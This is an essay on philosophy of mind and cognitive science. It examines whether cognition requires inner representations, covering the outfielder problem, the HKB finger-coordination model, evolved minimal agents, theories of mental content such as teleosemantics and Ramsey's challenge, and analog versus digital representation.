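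Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, tried to separate the two models by changing gravity. They analysed 11 people who ran after virtual footballs under normal gravity and under gravity 10% stronger or weaker. With stronger gravity, people tended to move away from the ball, although cancelling its optical acceleration would have taken them towards it. Their movements fitted better with a model in which the fielder combines what she sees with values for gravity and the ball's size to estimate when and where the ball will land, and revises these estimates as she runs. The fit was best when the value for gravity was a weighted average of the Earth's (19%) and the simulated one (81%), as if people partly expected ordinary gravity and so overestimated how long the ball would stay up when gravity was stronger. Aguado and López-Moliner point out that the two models make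 almost the same predictions without altered gravity, as in the experiment by Fink and his colleagues. The virtual ball vanished for the last tenth of each flight, which may have encouraged people to predict, although the analysis used only their paths before it vanished.

This counts against the simple rule, but not necessarily against Chemero. The better model includes a value for gravity, but so does the equation for Watt's governor, and nobody thinks the governor represents gravity. Aguado and López-Moliner lean against the idea that the visual system represents the expected gravity internally. The estimated landing point is a better candidate for a representation. The model sets the fielder's speed by dividing the distance to that point by the time left, so an inner state that stands for a future place guides her running. An ecological psychologist could reply that the estimate is just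 a more complicated pattern in the light reaching the fielder now. It is hard to see which experiment would decide between these descriptions while the ball is in view.

Hidden balls are a better test. In *Catching What We Can't See* (2012), people used a computer mouse to intercept simulated fly balls. Some balls disappeared before landing, and for some, gravity was removed or strengthened during the descent. *Filling gaps in visual motion for target capture* (2015) reports that people relied mostly on prediction when the ball was hidden. Those who had never seen the altered flights made the errors expected of someone who assumes normal gravity. With the ball hidden, they had no pattern in the light to follow, so something in them must have stood in for the rest of the flight, and it was inaccurate when the ball was weightless.

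Optical acceleration cancellation also doesn't explain how a fielder perceives the affordance that matters most to her, whether she can catch the ball at all. In *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* (2017), Postma, Smith and colleagues found that people don't base this judgement on optical acceleration. A fielder can use Chapman's rule to choose which way to run, but she needs something else to judge whether it is worth trying. That could still be ecological information, since how fast she can run is a fact about her body, but it would have to be of a different kind.

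### Moving two fingers in rhythm

Anyone can try the second example, which involves wagging both index fingers from side to side. In the in-phase pattern, the fingers mirror each other, moving inwards together and outwards together. In the anti-phase pattern, one finger moves inwards while the other moves outwards, like a pair of windscreen wipers. Both are easy at a slow pace. As the pace increases, the anti-phase pattern becomes shaky, and at some point the fingers slip involuntarily into the in-phase pattern.

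Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz published a model of this in 1985, which psychologists call the HKB model. Its main variable is the relative phase φ, which measures how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. It is 0 for in-phase movement and π, or half a cycle, for anti-phase movement:

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

The parameters a and b are positive, and the ratio b/a falls as the fingers move faster. Both sines are zero at φ = 0 and at φ = π, so both patterns are equilibria at any pace. Whether a person can keep one up depends on what happens after a small disturbance. Suppose the fingers are a small amount ε away from perfect anti-phase, so that φ = π + ε. For small ε, sin(π + ε) is about −ε and sin(2π + 2ε) is about 2ε, which gives:

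dε/dt ≈ (a − 4b) ε

The disturbance dies away if 4b is greater than a and grows if 4b is smaller, so the anti-phase pattern becomes unstable when b/a falls below 1/4. The same calculation around φ = 0 gives dε/dt ≈ −(a + 4b) ε. Here the disturbance always shrinks, so the in-phase pattern stays stable at every pace.

The calculation also predicts what happens just before the slip. If a = 1 and b = 0.5, a disturbance shrinks at a rate of 1. With b = 0.3 the rate is only 0.2, so the fingers take five times as long to recover. With b = 0.2 the disturbance grows. Near the threshold, people should therefore recover more slowly from a nudge (critical slowing down), and the small random variations in their movements should add up to larger wobbles (critical fluctuations).

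The model explains a sudden, unintended change without any stored rule such as "above two beats a second, switch". But leaving representations of the movement out of the equation doesn't show that the brain has none, since the equation also leaves out the muscles and neurons that move the fingers.

### Did the finger model lead to discoveries?

Chemero argued that the HKB model had served as a guide to discovery as well as a description, and listed cases in which researchers extended it to new phenomena. This matters because representational theories suggest experiments. For instance, a psychologist who thinks that people store words by sound will check whether they confuse words that sound alike. If the dynamical stance only let scientists describe behaviour they already knew about, it would be a poor way to do science, however good the descriptions.

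The psychologist Andrew Wilson, who shares Chemero's opposition to representations, thought this was a mistake. Chemero had credited the model with predicting that people can't maintain anti-phase movement at high speed, and that only the in-phase and anti-phase patterns are stable. Wilson pointed out that Haken, Kelso and Bunz had built the model to fit these findings. The model did predict slowing and fluctuations near the threshold, but these follow from the general theory of such transitions and aren't specific to finger movements. In most of Chemero's other cases, Wilson argued, researchers had found something the model couldn't account for and added a term to it. They added one for limbs that naturally swing at different tempos, and others for handedness and attention. When they extended the model to learning, it made new predictions, but these failed.

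In a public reply, Chemero conceded that he had cited the wrong paper for one case, describing an experiment without any training as an example of learning. He also agreed that a theory guides discovery better than a set of models does, and that the HKB model had run its course. But he maintained that scientists can do good work without committing to a theory, and that more than a decade of experiments inspired by the model showed that a family of models can guide research. Wilson accepted that the model had given dynamical psychology a real start, but thought researchers had held on to it for too long.

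One case on Chemero's list seems stronger than Wilson allowed. In 1990 Richard Schmidt, Claudia Carello and Michael Turvey found the same slip from anti-phase to in-phase movement when the two limbs belonged to different people. We would have no reason to expect this if the slip came only from the way one brain sends commands to two hands. The model made the experiment natural to try because its equation doesn't specify what connects the limbs. Chemero called this social coordination, while Wilson called it perceptual because each person was responding to the sight of the other's movements. Wilson's description points to a gap in the model, which has no account of what people perceive about each other's movements.

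Wilson preferred a model by Geoffrey Bingham, in which some rhythms are harder to keep up because the relation between the two movements is harder to perceive. People have more trouble perceiving that relation when the limbs move at different speeds. Bingham's model belongs to the ecological tradition, so if Wilson is right, Chemero loses an example but can keep his programme. He would have to rely more on Gibson's theory of information and less on the mathematics of dynamical systems, and his next chapters go in that direction.

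### Creatures that compare sizes

Catching a ball in view and wagging fingers require little memory. Randall Beer has studied simulated creatures, which he calls minimally cognitive agents, whose tasks require a little more. He produces their small neural networks by artificial evolution, as the Sussex researchers did with their robots. One agent he analysed in 2003 moves from side to side beneath falling objects, catching circles and avoiding diamonds. The agents are far simpler than any animal, but Beer can record the state of every neuron at every moment.

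In 2015 Beer and Paul Williams analysed an agent with a harder task. The agent watches one object fall. A second object then falls, and the agent has to catch or avoid it depending on whether it is larger or smaller than the first, which has gone by the time the agent acts.

Beer and Williams analysed the agent in two ways. In one, a dynamical analysis, they treat the states of all the neurons as a point moving through a space with one dimension per neuron. Early in the second object's fall, the point heads for a single attractor whatever the objects' sizes. Later, two attractors replace it, one leading to a catch and the other to avoidance, and the point goes to one of them. Such a change in the layout of attractors is called a bifurcation. The loss of anti-phase stability in the fingers is another example.

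The other analysis uses mutual information to measure how much information each neuron's state carries about the first object's size over time, and to trace where that information is when the second object appears. One neuron carried the most information about which object was larger during the period when the catching and avoiding paths were furthest apart. The dynamical analysis can follow the agent through a single trial, but the informational one has to compare many trials, because a neuron's state carries information about size only if it would have been different for a different size. Beer and Williams regard the two analyses as complementary.

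The dynamical analysis also depends on decisions about what to hold constant. The agent's sensory input keeps changing as the object falls and the agent moves. To find the attractors, Beer and Williams held the input at its value at one moment, worked out where the neurons would settle, and repeated this for later moments. They could have written equations for the agent and its surroundings as one system with nothing held fixed, but the split into two attractors would have been much harder to see. Van Gelder similarly treated the engine's speed as a constant in the equation for the governor's arms.

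This is legitimate, but it weakens an argument that van Gelder drew from the governor. He thought that because the governor operates smoothly and continuously, it has no distinct steps that could be called computations. But the number of parts and steps in a description depends partly on what the modeller chose to hold fixed. Smooth equations can describe a system that also goes through distinct stages, so their smoothness doesn't rule out such stages.

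In one of his own studies, Beer worked with Phattanasri and Chiel to evolve agents that had to learn which of two smells went with edible food, while the researchers unpredictably swapped the smells. The simplest successful agents had three neurons. The researchers held the inputs fixed to find the attractors, then recorded an agent's state after each smell and each reward or punishment. The states fell into a few clusters, and the movements between clusters formed a finite state machine, one of the simplest models of a computer, which consists of a list of states and rules for passing between them. This dynamical analysis led them to describe the circuits in computational terms, and they wrote in 2007 that the circuits work by implementing such machines.

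These agents show that a system can remember and compare without designed symbols, and that dynamics can explain how, but they don't show that it can do so without an internal stand-in. After the first object has gone, something in the size-comparing agent must still depend on that object's size, or the agent couldn't choose correctly. By Chemero's definition, that trace is a representation. As with the scanner's image file, a scientist needs the trace to explain the behaviour, because the agent catches one object and avoids another of the same size.

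### Absent and abstract things

Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio had made this objection in general form in 1994, when they described Clark's "representation-hungry" problems. Some of these problems concern absent things, while others concern things that are present but share no simple physical property. A burglar looking for things worth stealing may take a painting, a ring and a passport. No single pattern in the light reaching the burglar's eyes distinguishes these from other things, so something in the burglar has to group them.

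By 2002, critics of dynamicism often accepted dynamical accounts of movement but insisted on representations for thought, language and memory, as Keijzer (2002) reports in *Representation in dynamical and embodied cognition*. He illustrates what they had in mind with a toy robot built by Christopher Longuet-Higgins, which roamed a table without any sensor for the edge. Under its base it carried a piece of sandpaper in the shape of the table. The robot's main wheels drove two small wheels that shifted the paper, so that the position of the small wheels on the paper always matched the robot's position on the table. When a small wheel met a ridge at the end of the paper, an alarm rang and someone came to rescue the robot. If a person held the robot in the air and turned its wheels, it would sound the alarm for an edge that wasn't there.

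Keijzer thinks cognitive science should reserve the word "representation" for inner models like this one, which guide behaviour when the senses don't provide enough information. He argues that the inner states in dynamical accounts are different enough to need another name. His proposal would make it easier to call catching a visible ball non-representational, but it gives no reason to think people can plan a journey without a model.

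Chemero's first reply was an experiment by Iris van Rooij, Raoul Bongers and Pim Haselager, published in 2002. According to *Chemero (2009), Chapter 2*, participants had to imagine using a rod to reach a target, and a simple dynamical model correctly predicted the general pattern of their answers. Because the action was imaginary, the task is a mild case of a representation-hungry problem. But the model describes how the answers vary, and a person could only give sensible answers if something in her reflected how far she would reach with the rod. The experiment shows that dynamical models can describe judgements about imagined actions, but few representationalists would deny that.

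Damian Stephen, James Dixon and Robert Isenhower (2009) ran more ambitious experiments, in which participants looked at a chain of interlocking gears and said which way the last one would turn, given the direction of the first. At first, participants traced the push from gear to gear with a finger. Later they discovered that neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions, so they could just alternate along the chain. The researchers recorded the tracing movements and calculated their entropy, here a measure of disorder. A peak in entropy followed by a fall predicted the discovery. In a second study, participants made the discovery sooner when the researchers made the display less predictable. This is what one would expect if an insight resembles the slip in the finger experiment, where an old pattern has to become unstable before a new one can replace it.

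Chemero presented these experiments as an extension of the HKB model, but after Wilson's criticism he agreed that they came from the general theory of phase transitions. They are still the best evidence that dynamics can explain something about abstract thought, because they use finger movements to predict when people will discover a rule. They don't explain what people can do with the rule afterwards. Someone who has understood alternation can work out that the hundredth gear in a chain turns the opposite way from the first, even if she has only heard about the chain, and she doesn't need to trace the gears. The paper's title, *Dynamics of Representational Change*, also suggests that the aim was to explain how representations change, not to show that there are none.

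Jan Degenaar and Erik Myin give a different reply to Clark and Toribio in *Representation-hunger reconsidered* (2014). They argue that thinking about absent or abstract things can't settle the dispute, because whether it requires representations depends on whether simpler kinds of cognition do. Suppose a woman goes back to the kitchen for the keys she left there. Putting them down must have left some lasting change in her brain that now leads her to the kitchen. A representationalist says that this change represents where the keys are. Degenaar and Myin can accept the change and ask what makes it about the keys and not just an effect of having put them down. If past experience can shape how someone responds to a thing in front of her without giving her inner states with content, it is not obvious why it couldn't do the same when the thing is elsewhere.

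Degenaar and Myin seem right that absence alone doesn't prove content, since a footprint also remains after the foot is gone. But if the woman's keys are no longer in the kitchen, we would naturally say she was wrong about where they were, while nobody would call a footprint wrong. Degenaar and Myin also don't offer another account of how she plans a new route when the usual door is locked, so their argument protects the radical position from a quick refutation without explaining any more behaviour. Explaining her planning requires inner states that vary with absent things, and recordings from animals' brains have found activity related to places where the animal is not. The radical can still deny that such states have content, and whether they do depends on what it takes for a physical state to be about something.

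## What would make a physical state inside a system be about anything?

If someone flicks a small lead pellet past a frog, the frog will often snap at it. Cells in its visual system become active when something small and dark moves nearby, and their activity triggers the snap. Around a pond, such things are mostly insects, so the frog often gets a meal. We would naturally say that the frog mistook the pellet for a fly, which requires that something inside the frog was about flies, or at least about food. Philosophers disagree about whether anything was.

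### The hard problem of content

The best-known argument that nothing in the frog was about the fly comes from Hutto and Myin's books *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) and *Evolving Enactivism*. It starts from the common idea that brain states carry information. Miłkowski's *The Hard Problem of Content* (2015) quotes the first book's definition, on which one state of affairs carries information about another if the two "covary lawfully, or reliably enough". The frog's cells carry information about flies in this sense, because they are usually active when a fly passes and usually quiet otherwise.

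Many things in nature covary, such as smoke and fire. A state with content also represents the world as being a certain way, and it can be wrong. Suppose the frog's cells become active a hundred times in a summer, ninety-five times for a fly and five times for a pellet. Their activity covaries strongly with flies, and even more strongly with flies-or-pellets. As with the outlet that looked like a face, these correlations give no basis for calling the five responses to pellets errors. A correlation can't be true or false, so a state that only covaries with something has no content.

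The hard problem of content is to explain where truth and falsity come from, using only what the natural sciences provide. In his review *Radicalizing Enactivism*, Roberts describes the choice that Hutto and Myin offer anyone who believes in informational content. One option is to accept that information is only covariance and therefore isn't content. The other is to hold that content is a basic feature of nature that nothing else explains, as some philosophers think conscious experience is. Miłkowski agrees that covariance isn't content, but says hardly any major theorist thinks it is. In his view, major theorists add something to covariance that solves the problem.

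### No content, or no use for it?

Chemero accepts that the arms of Watt's governor represent the engine's speed, but objects that saying so predicts nothing new. Hutto and Myin doubt that the arms represent anything. Steiner (2014), in *Enacting anti-representationalism*, calls the first position methodological and the second ontological, and someone can hold either without the other. Even if content doesn't exist, it might still be a useful fiction, like the frictionless surfaces in physics textbooks. Hutto, in *Enriching Radically Enactive Cognitive Science*, lists this as one of the roles that talk of representations might play.

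On its own, though, the hard problem doesn't show that the frog's brain lacks content. Steiner, who opposes representationalism, points out that philosophers may yet solve it. He adds that scientists kept the words "atom" and "gene" while changing their minds about what atoms and genes are. "Mental representation" could likewise turn out to refer to something real in the brain that has no content.

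In the comments on Gualtiero Piccinini's blog post *Radicalizing Enactivism?*, Hutto denied that he and Myin had offered a conclusive argument. Their point was that if nobody has a working theory of content, nobody can dismiss enactivism on the grounds that cognition obviously needs content. This is much weaker than the claim that basic minds have no content, and it seems to be about as much as the argument supports. To defend the stronger claim, Hutto and Myin also argue that science can fully explain how animals deal with their surroundings without mentioning content, which is close to Chemero's argument.

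### Why language is different

Hutto and Myin think that people who use language have thoughts that can be true or false. Thompson (2018), reviewing *Evolving Enactivism*, describes how they think these thoughts arose. First, creatures whose minds lacked content learned from one another by imitating and by attending to the same things. Then communities developed public symbols, and with them the practice of making claims. Whether a claim is true depends on how things are, not on what anyone says about them. If a child calls a pellet a fly, others can correct her and she can come to see that she was wrong, but nobody can correct a frog that snaps at a pellet in this way.

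The account looks circular, because only something with a mind can join in a social practice. If a mind's states must have content to be directed at anything, content would have to exist before the practices that are supposed to create it. Hutto and Myin therefore argue for a kind of directedness without content, which they call "ur-intentionality". The frog targets flies in this sense because its snapping evolved to catch them, but it doesn't represent them as flies or as anything else.

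Critics have accused Hutto and Myin of a double standard. Piccinini argues that their argument proves too much, because if natural facts can't give content to a frog's brain, they can't give it to a sentence either. Miłkowski adds that nobody has a complete theory of truth for a natural language. We can say what would make a simple English sentence true, and vision scientists can do about the same for simple perceptual states. He concludes that Hutto and Myin should either accept mental content or deny that anything is ever true, and the second option would undermine their own book.

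Hutto and Myin reply that they draw on more than their rivals do, including anthropology and developmental psychology, so a problem their rivals can't solve may be only hard for them. Their reply is consistent, because covariation and natural selection don't provide correction by other people. But Thompson, a founder of enactivism who shares their doubts about inner representations, finds no explanatory model of how social practices produce content, only "a proposal for an account". Roberts also points out that if perceiving has no content, as Hutto and Myin hold, it is hard to say what separates an accurate experience from an illusion, even for adult humans. On their view, a stick that looks bent in water would mislead only someone who judged that it was bent.

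### The job description challenge

The philosopher William Ramsey thinks that before asking where content comes from, we need to settle what an inner state has to do in a system to serve as a representation there. He called this the job description challenge in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007). Everyone can say what a map does for a traveller. A scientist who finds a "representation" in a brain should be able to say what comparable job it does for the animal, beyond helping to cause behaviour.

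A mere detector fails the challenge. In the frog, light from the moving object excites cells in the eye, which excite cells in the brain, which trigger the tongue. Each stage responds reliably to the one before it and causes the next. The firing pin of a gun, one of Ramsey's comparisons, links the trigger to the cartridge in the same way. It moves when someone pulls the trigger, as it was designed to, yet nobody thinks it represents the pull. We can explain the frog's behavior equally well if we call its cells a relay instead of a representation.

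*Metaphor and Truth*, Tonneau's (2011) review of Ramsey's book, reports that only one kind of state passes the test, the structured representation that computational theories of mind assume. Such a state works like a map, in that the relations among its parts mirror relations in the target. The toy robot with the sandpaper under its base would pass, because it used its position on the paper in place of its position on the table. Ramsey's conclusion partly supports Chemero because, as Steiner notes, it implies that many explanations scientists call representational already do without representations.

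One objection is that a detector's importance depends on what the rest of the system can do with it. Miłkowski describes a lamp that goes off when his stereo does. The lamp has only two states, but it can affect many of his choices and much of his reasoning. A frog that could use the same cells to decide whether to hunt, wait or move to another pond would be harder to compare to a gun. Ramsey's verdict seems right for the real frog's cells because they lead to so few responses, but it may not hold for every detector.

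Ramsey (2016), in *Untangling two questions about mental representation*, argues that some theories that look like rivals are complementary, because one concerns what makes a state function as a representation and another concerns what gives it its content. A theory of content could therefore be right about what the frog's state would represent if it represented anything, and Ramsey could also be right that the state doesn't function as a representation.

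### Content from biological function

Most attempts to solve the hard problem combine covariation with biological function. A thing's function is what evolution or learning selected it to do, and it keeps that function even when it fails, as a stopped heart is still for pumping blood. The philosopher Fred Dretske used this to explain error. As Miłkowski presents Dretske's view, a state indicates flies just by covarying with them, and an indication can't be false, because without a fly there is nothing to indicate. But a state can have the *function* of indicating flies. It keeps that function when a pellet sets it off, and anything that then relies on it as a sign of a fly is in error.

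Learning can supply such functions too. Suppose a wasp stings a frog, and the frog learns to avoid striped insects. Some state in its brain now controls the avoidance. In the discussion beneath *Radicalizing Enactivism?*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner defended Dretske by asking why learning gives control to one neural state rather than another. It does so because that state covaried with the wasps during learning, an explanation that doesn't presuppose content.

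Function seems to allow for error, but it doesn't obviously settle what the error is about. Jerry Fodor raised this objection using the example of the frog, whose cells responded to things in the pond that were at once flies, food and small dark moving things. In a passage that Thompson quotes, Fodor wrote that "Darwin cares how many flies you eat", but not under what description you eat them. Natural selection favoured frogs that ate these things, and would have done so whichever description we prefer.

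Ruth Millikan tries to narrow down the signal's content by looking at its consumer, the parts of the frog that use it. The tongue and stomach can do what evolution selected them for only if there is food where the frog snaps, so the content is roughly that there is food there. When the frog snaps at a pellet, the signal is false. Karen Neander looks instead at the producer, the visual system that generates the signal. Its function is to respond to certain visible features, because a frog's eye can detect shape and movement but not nutritional value. On her account, the content is roughly that something small and dark is moving there. This is true of the pellet, so the frog sees correctly even though it gets no food.

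Neander's answer fits better with how neuroscientists explain the frog's vision, and Millikan's with why the frog has such vision at all. Both may therefore be describing real functions, which would leave open which function fixes the content. The indeterminacy matters less in other cases. For example, the signal a pellet triggers is false whether its content is "fly" or "food". Buckner said he had never seen a case in which psychologists needed to separate properties that always go together as a matter of natural law. But a pellet can be small, dark and moving without being a fly. A theory of content therefore has to specify whether the frog's signal represents flies or small dark moving things.

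Hutto and Myin make a more basic objection, that functions provide standards of success and failure but not of truth. A stopped heart has failed without being wrong about anything. Defenders of Millikan can reply that the frog's cells, nerves and tongue all worked, and the snap failed only because conditions in the world were not what the snap required. That looks more like falsity than a stopped heart does. Yet most sperm also fail to reach an egg, often for the same reason, and nobody calls them false. The only clear difference is that the frog's signal varies with its surroundings and guides an action, and Millikan builds both features into her definition. Whether they amount to content or only to "targeting" is close to a question about words, and Piccinini is willing to call the frog's states "schmepresentations" instead.

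Functional theories also make content depend on history. If lightning in a swamp assembled an exact copy of the frog, the copy would snap at flies just as well, but its cells would have no functions and so no content. Millikan accepts this, but anyone who thinks that content should explain how an animal behaves now may find it hard to accept.

### Correlations that explain success

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) also uses functions to explain content, but with stricter requirements. The system must have a task function, an outcome that it produces robustly, from different starting points and in different conditions, and that natural selection, learning or the system's own survival has stabilised. Its inner states must also have an exploitable relation to the world, such as a correlation, that the system can use to produce the outcome. The content of a state is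 then the condition whose correlation with the state most directly explains how the system achieves the outcome.

The frog catches food in many positions and from many angles, and evolution favoured its ancestors for doing so. We can therefore ask why snaps that depend on this signal so often produce a meal. The signal's correlation with food at that spot explains this directly, whereas its correlation with small dark things explains it only because such things are usually food. So Shea's account also seems to give the signal the content "food there", which makes it false when the pellet triggers it. An advantage over Dretske's account is that content has a clear explanatory purpose, since the signal's truth or falsity explains why a snap succeeds or fails.

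A critic can accept the whole explanation and still ask why we should call the signal true. The signal correlates with food, food was present this time, and the frog ate. Calling the signal true seems to repeat that food was present. Shea answers that the repetition is useful because the same pattern, in which correct representation leads to success, covers frogs, people and machines that otherwise have little in common.

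Shea's account also depends on what counts as explaining success "directly". Evolution stabilised eating, but it also stabilised hitting small moving objects with the tongue, as a means to eating. If hitting them is the task, the correlation with small moving objects explains success most directly, and the content is again the one Neander proposes. Shea therefore needs a principled way to choose between outcomes when one is a means to another.

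### Content as an aid to explanation

Frances Egan argues that there is no hidden fact about which content is right. She distinguishes between the mathematical function that a mechanism computes and the everyday content that scientists assign to its states. Some cells in the frog's eye compute, roughly, the difference between the light falling on a small patch and the light around it. They would still compute the same mathematical function if someone moved the frog to a place without flies or wired the cells to a microphone, and that function belongs to the theory of the mechanism. Egan calls "There is a fly" an intentional gloss, which scientists add to connect the mathematics with the ability they set out to explain.

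A gloss can vary with its purpose. A physiologist studying what the eye can distinguish may say that the frog's state represents a small dark moving thing, while an ecologist studying how frogs feed may say that it represents prey. Responding to the pellet is a mistake on the ecologist's gloss but not on the physiologist's, and Egan sees no need to choose between them. Chemero also spoke of a representational gloss but thought scientists could leave it out. Egan thinks cognitive science needs it, because without it we would have a piece of mathematics and not know that it was about seeing.

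This explains why Fodor's question has been so hard to answer, but it leaves content with no causal power. A scientist's gloss can't make the frog's tongue move. Egan accepts this, since the vehicles and the mathematics causally explain the behavior. A more troubling objection is that someone has to supply the gloss. The scientist who assigns content to the frog's states has thoughts about frogs, and if those thoughts have content only because someone else assigns it, the explanation never ends. Egan's view is therefore more convincing as an account of states inside computational models than as a theory of all meaning.

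### What an experimenter can find and change

Rosa Cao defers even more to scientific practice. On her pragmatist account, something is a representation if and only if we can identify it, identify it again later, and manipulate it so that it does what we think a representation ought to do in that context. Identifying it requires a probe, which is a way of picking the state out. Requiring that we can identify it again rules out arbitrary patterns that a clever analyst could find in almost any data. Cao intends the account to cover both brains and artificial networks.

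For the frog, a researcher would use an electrode to find cells that respond when something small passes, then find them again in later trials and other frogs. Next, she would stimulate them with nothing in view. If the frog snapped at the spot where prey would have been, that would be good evidence that the cells represent prey there. To find out whether they represent food in particular, she would have to decide which intervention would count as evidence, and Cao expects that to depend on the research question.

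The account's great merit is that experimenters can act on it. But it would also count a firing pin as a representation, since a gunsmith can identify the pin, find it again and push it to set off the cartridge. To exclude the pin, Cao has to appeal to what representations ought to do, which was Ramsey's question. It also seems odd that a cell should start to represent something when a researcher acquires the right electrode, though Cao could reply that someone only needs to be able, in principle, to find and change it.

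Cao gave Hutto and Myin some support in an earlier paper (2012), where she argued that a single neuron responds only to local conditions, such as chemical signals from its neighbours, which evolution has coordinated with events outside the animal. Hutto and Myin, in another post on *Evolving Enactivism*, accept this and extend it to all neural activity. But what is true of a single neuron isn't automatically true of many neurons working together. A weather service can issue a forecast that no single employee knows, and a whole frog deals with flies even if none of its neurons does.

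### Representations in the light

Some ecological psychologists have come to think that their own theory contains representations. Sabrina Golonka writes in her blog post *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* that, while reading Bechtel's defence of representations, she realised that ecological information met his criteria. Bechtel had quoted a definition from Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence. On this definition, X designates Y for a process P if feeding X into P makes what P does depend on Y.

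The fielder's fly ball fits this definition. X is the changing pattern in the light, Y is the ball's flight, and P is her running. The flight determines the pattern by the laws of optics, so when she runs according to the pattern, her running depends on the flight. The pattern also meets van Gelder's own description of a representation as a state that stands in for another by a general scheme and so makes appropriate behaviour possible. Golonka concluded that representations might be central to cognition yet lie entirely outside the organism.

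Golonka saw two advantages in treating patterns in light as representations. Nobody would have to explain how inner symbols acquire meaning, because natural law connects the pattern to its source. Researchers could also measure the pattern, whereas they struggle to say which neural activity is a given representation. She offered the idea tentatively, warning that she might denounce it the next day. A reader then asked why only patterns outside the body should count. In an intercom, the changing voltage in the wire designates the speaker's voice by the same definition, even though the wire is inside the device. Golonka was willing to suppose that neural activity might count too, provided nobody concluded that brains have to build up a picture from inadequate evidence. *Ecological Representations* (2019), her paper with Wilson, extended the analysis to the neural activity that ecological information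 causes.

The frog is a problem for the first advantage. A fly and a pellet can produce the same pattern at its eye, so no law connects that pattern with flies alone. Golonka mentions research suggesting that richer patterns can distinguish a great deal, including whether someone lifting a light box is pretending it is heavy. Perhaps some richer pattern in the light distinguishes flies from pellets, but the frog doesn't respond to it. The pattern it responds to is lawfully connected only with small moving things, and the pellet is one of them. The closer the connection between a pattern and its source, the less room there is for the pattern to be false. Ecological information can therefore satisfy Newell's definition, which doesn't mention error, without being content by Hutto and Myin's standard.

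## Could the brain's representations be analog rather than symbolic?

If the angle of the arms on Watt's governor represents the engine's speed, the representation is analog rather than symbolic, because the angle grows as the engine speeds up. Rockwell (2013), in *Representation and Radical Empiricism*, argues that animals often rely on analog representations, and presents his position as more moderate than Chemero's.

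### Rockwell's middle position

Rockwell finds his model of analog representation in William James, to whom Chemero also traces his programme. In his radical empiricism, James held that we experience the relations between things as directly as the things themselves. Someone listening to a melody hears it rise without having to work out the rise from separate notes. James thought that philosophers created needless puzzles by cutting experience into pieces and then asking what joins them. Fodor's language of thought starts from such pieces. Its symbols are discrete, so a thought either contains the symbol for Mary or doesn't. Rockwell argues that biological cognition often relies on continuous representations instead.

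A cyclist keeping her balance might be using an analog representation. The further the bicycle tips, the further she turns the handlebars. An inner state that rises and falls with the tilt would be enough to guide her, while inner sentences about degrees of tilt would be a clumsy way to do the same thing.

*The View from Vector Space* (Stein, 2014) describes Rockwell's earlier work, which treats mental states as points in a high-dimensional space and learning as a change in that space's attractors. The philosopher Paul Churchland similarly thinks that the activity of many neurons specifies a face by its position in a space of possible faces. But Churchland is mainly concerned with the brain, whereas Rockwell thinks the mind also depends on the sense organs, the rest of the body and the world. He rejects the idea that psychologists could understand a mind from the inside alone, calling it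 the myth of "the machine in the machine". On his view, a cyclist's sense of balance involves her hands and the road as well as her neurons.

Rockwell concedes that analog representations are only borderline cases of representation. Similarly, someone could know everything about a beanbag and still hesitate to call it a chair. His clearest cases are hypotheses, which he explains using John Dewey's account of inquiry. On that account, an organism needs to inquire only when something disrupts its harmonious relationship with its environment. Suppose the bicycle starts pulling to the left. The cyclist guesses that the front tyre is soft and gets off to press it. Meanwhile, she has to represent the bicycle as something separate from herself (an "other", in Rockwell's term), and her guess may be false. Once she has pumped up the tyre, she can ride on without that representation. Rockwell concludes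 that we can legitimately call perception "direct", as Gibson did, because an organism in harmony with its environment doesn't need to make representations.

Rockwell is therefore closer to Chemero than the word "moderate" suggests. Neither thinks smooth riding requires a clear case of representation, and they differ mostly over whether to call a state that rises and falls with the tilt a representation. They have more to disagree about once the tyre goes soft, but even there Dewey may not support Rockwell. Dreon (2019), in *Framing cognition*, reads Dewey as largely agreeing with the enactivists, because he rejected the idea that cognition consists in forming a picture of an external world in the mind.

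Replying to Rockwell in *Does Inquiry Preempt Representation?*, Winters and Still Wagon Swan (2013) raised the question of how inquiry and representation are related. This is hard for Rockwell to answer, because Rockwell's clear cases of representation are products of inquiry. The cyclist had to notice that something was wrong before she could inquire into it, and it is natural to say that she noticed because the bicycle didn't go where she expected. If an expectation is a representation, then inquiry depends on existing representations. Rockwell could answer that the pull on the handlebars was enough to interrupt her, just as someone can trip without having predicted a flat pavement. That answer works for a stumble, but it doesn't explain why someone starts to worry when her friend hasn't arrived. Nothing pushes or pulls her, and her friend's absence disrupts her only because she expected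 her friend to come.

### What "analog" means

Rockwell pairs "analog" with "continuous" and "digital" with "discrete". Katz (2016) calls this the received view and contrasts it with the view that analog representations are structurally similar to what they represent and digital ones aren't. According to Adams (2018), the received view comes from mid-twentieth-century computing. Its critics include the philosopher David Lewis and, surprisingly, Fodor, who wrote about the distinction with Ned Block in 1972. They hold that analog representations vary systematically with what they represent, while digital ones use a positional notation, like the numeral "37", in which the 3 stands for thirty because of its position.

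The philosopher Corey Maley has developed the alternative furthest. His *Analog Computation and Representation* (2020) argues that the received view, that analog computation is essentially continuous, is "simply wrong". His evidence comes from the analog computers that engineers used in the twentieth century, which represented numbers by physical quantities, such as six volts for the number six. Maley describes a component with rotating hands, like those of a clock, which opened and closed circuits as they turned. Its output jumped from one voltage to another, but it was still analog because six volts stood for six.

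On Maley's account, a representation is analog if some magnitude of the vehicle specifies a magnitude of the target and keeps the same order. If a and b are two temperatures, and m(a) and m(b) are the heights of liquid that stand for them, then:

if a < b, then m(a) ≤ m(b)

The second sign is "less than or equal to" because a representation has limited resolution. Suppose a thermometer's column moves only in whole centimetres, one for each degree from 0 to 100. It has 101 possible heights for infinitely many temperatures. When the room warms from 37.2 to 37.6 degrees, the column may stay at 37 centimetres. But whenever the column rises, the temperature has risen. Mathematicians call a mapping that preserves order in this way a homomorphism. Some philosophers have required an isomorphism, in which every temperature has its own height. Maley thinks this is too strict, because it would exclude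 every thermometer that moves in steps and would make it hard to say that a coarse stopwatch and a fine one measure the same thing.

The order also has to be the natural one. Someone could stipulate that 12 centimetres stands for 0 degrees, 44 for 1 degree and 5 for 2 degrees, and then invent an ordering of heights that runs 12, 44, 5. The mapping would preserve the invented order, but it would not be analog, because a taller column would not indicate a warmer room.

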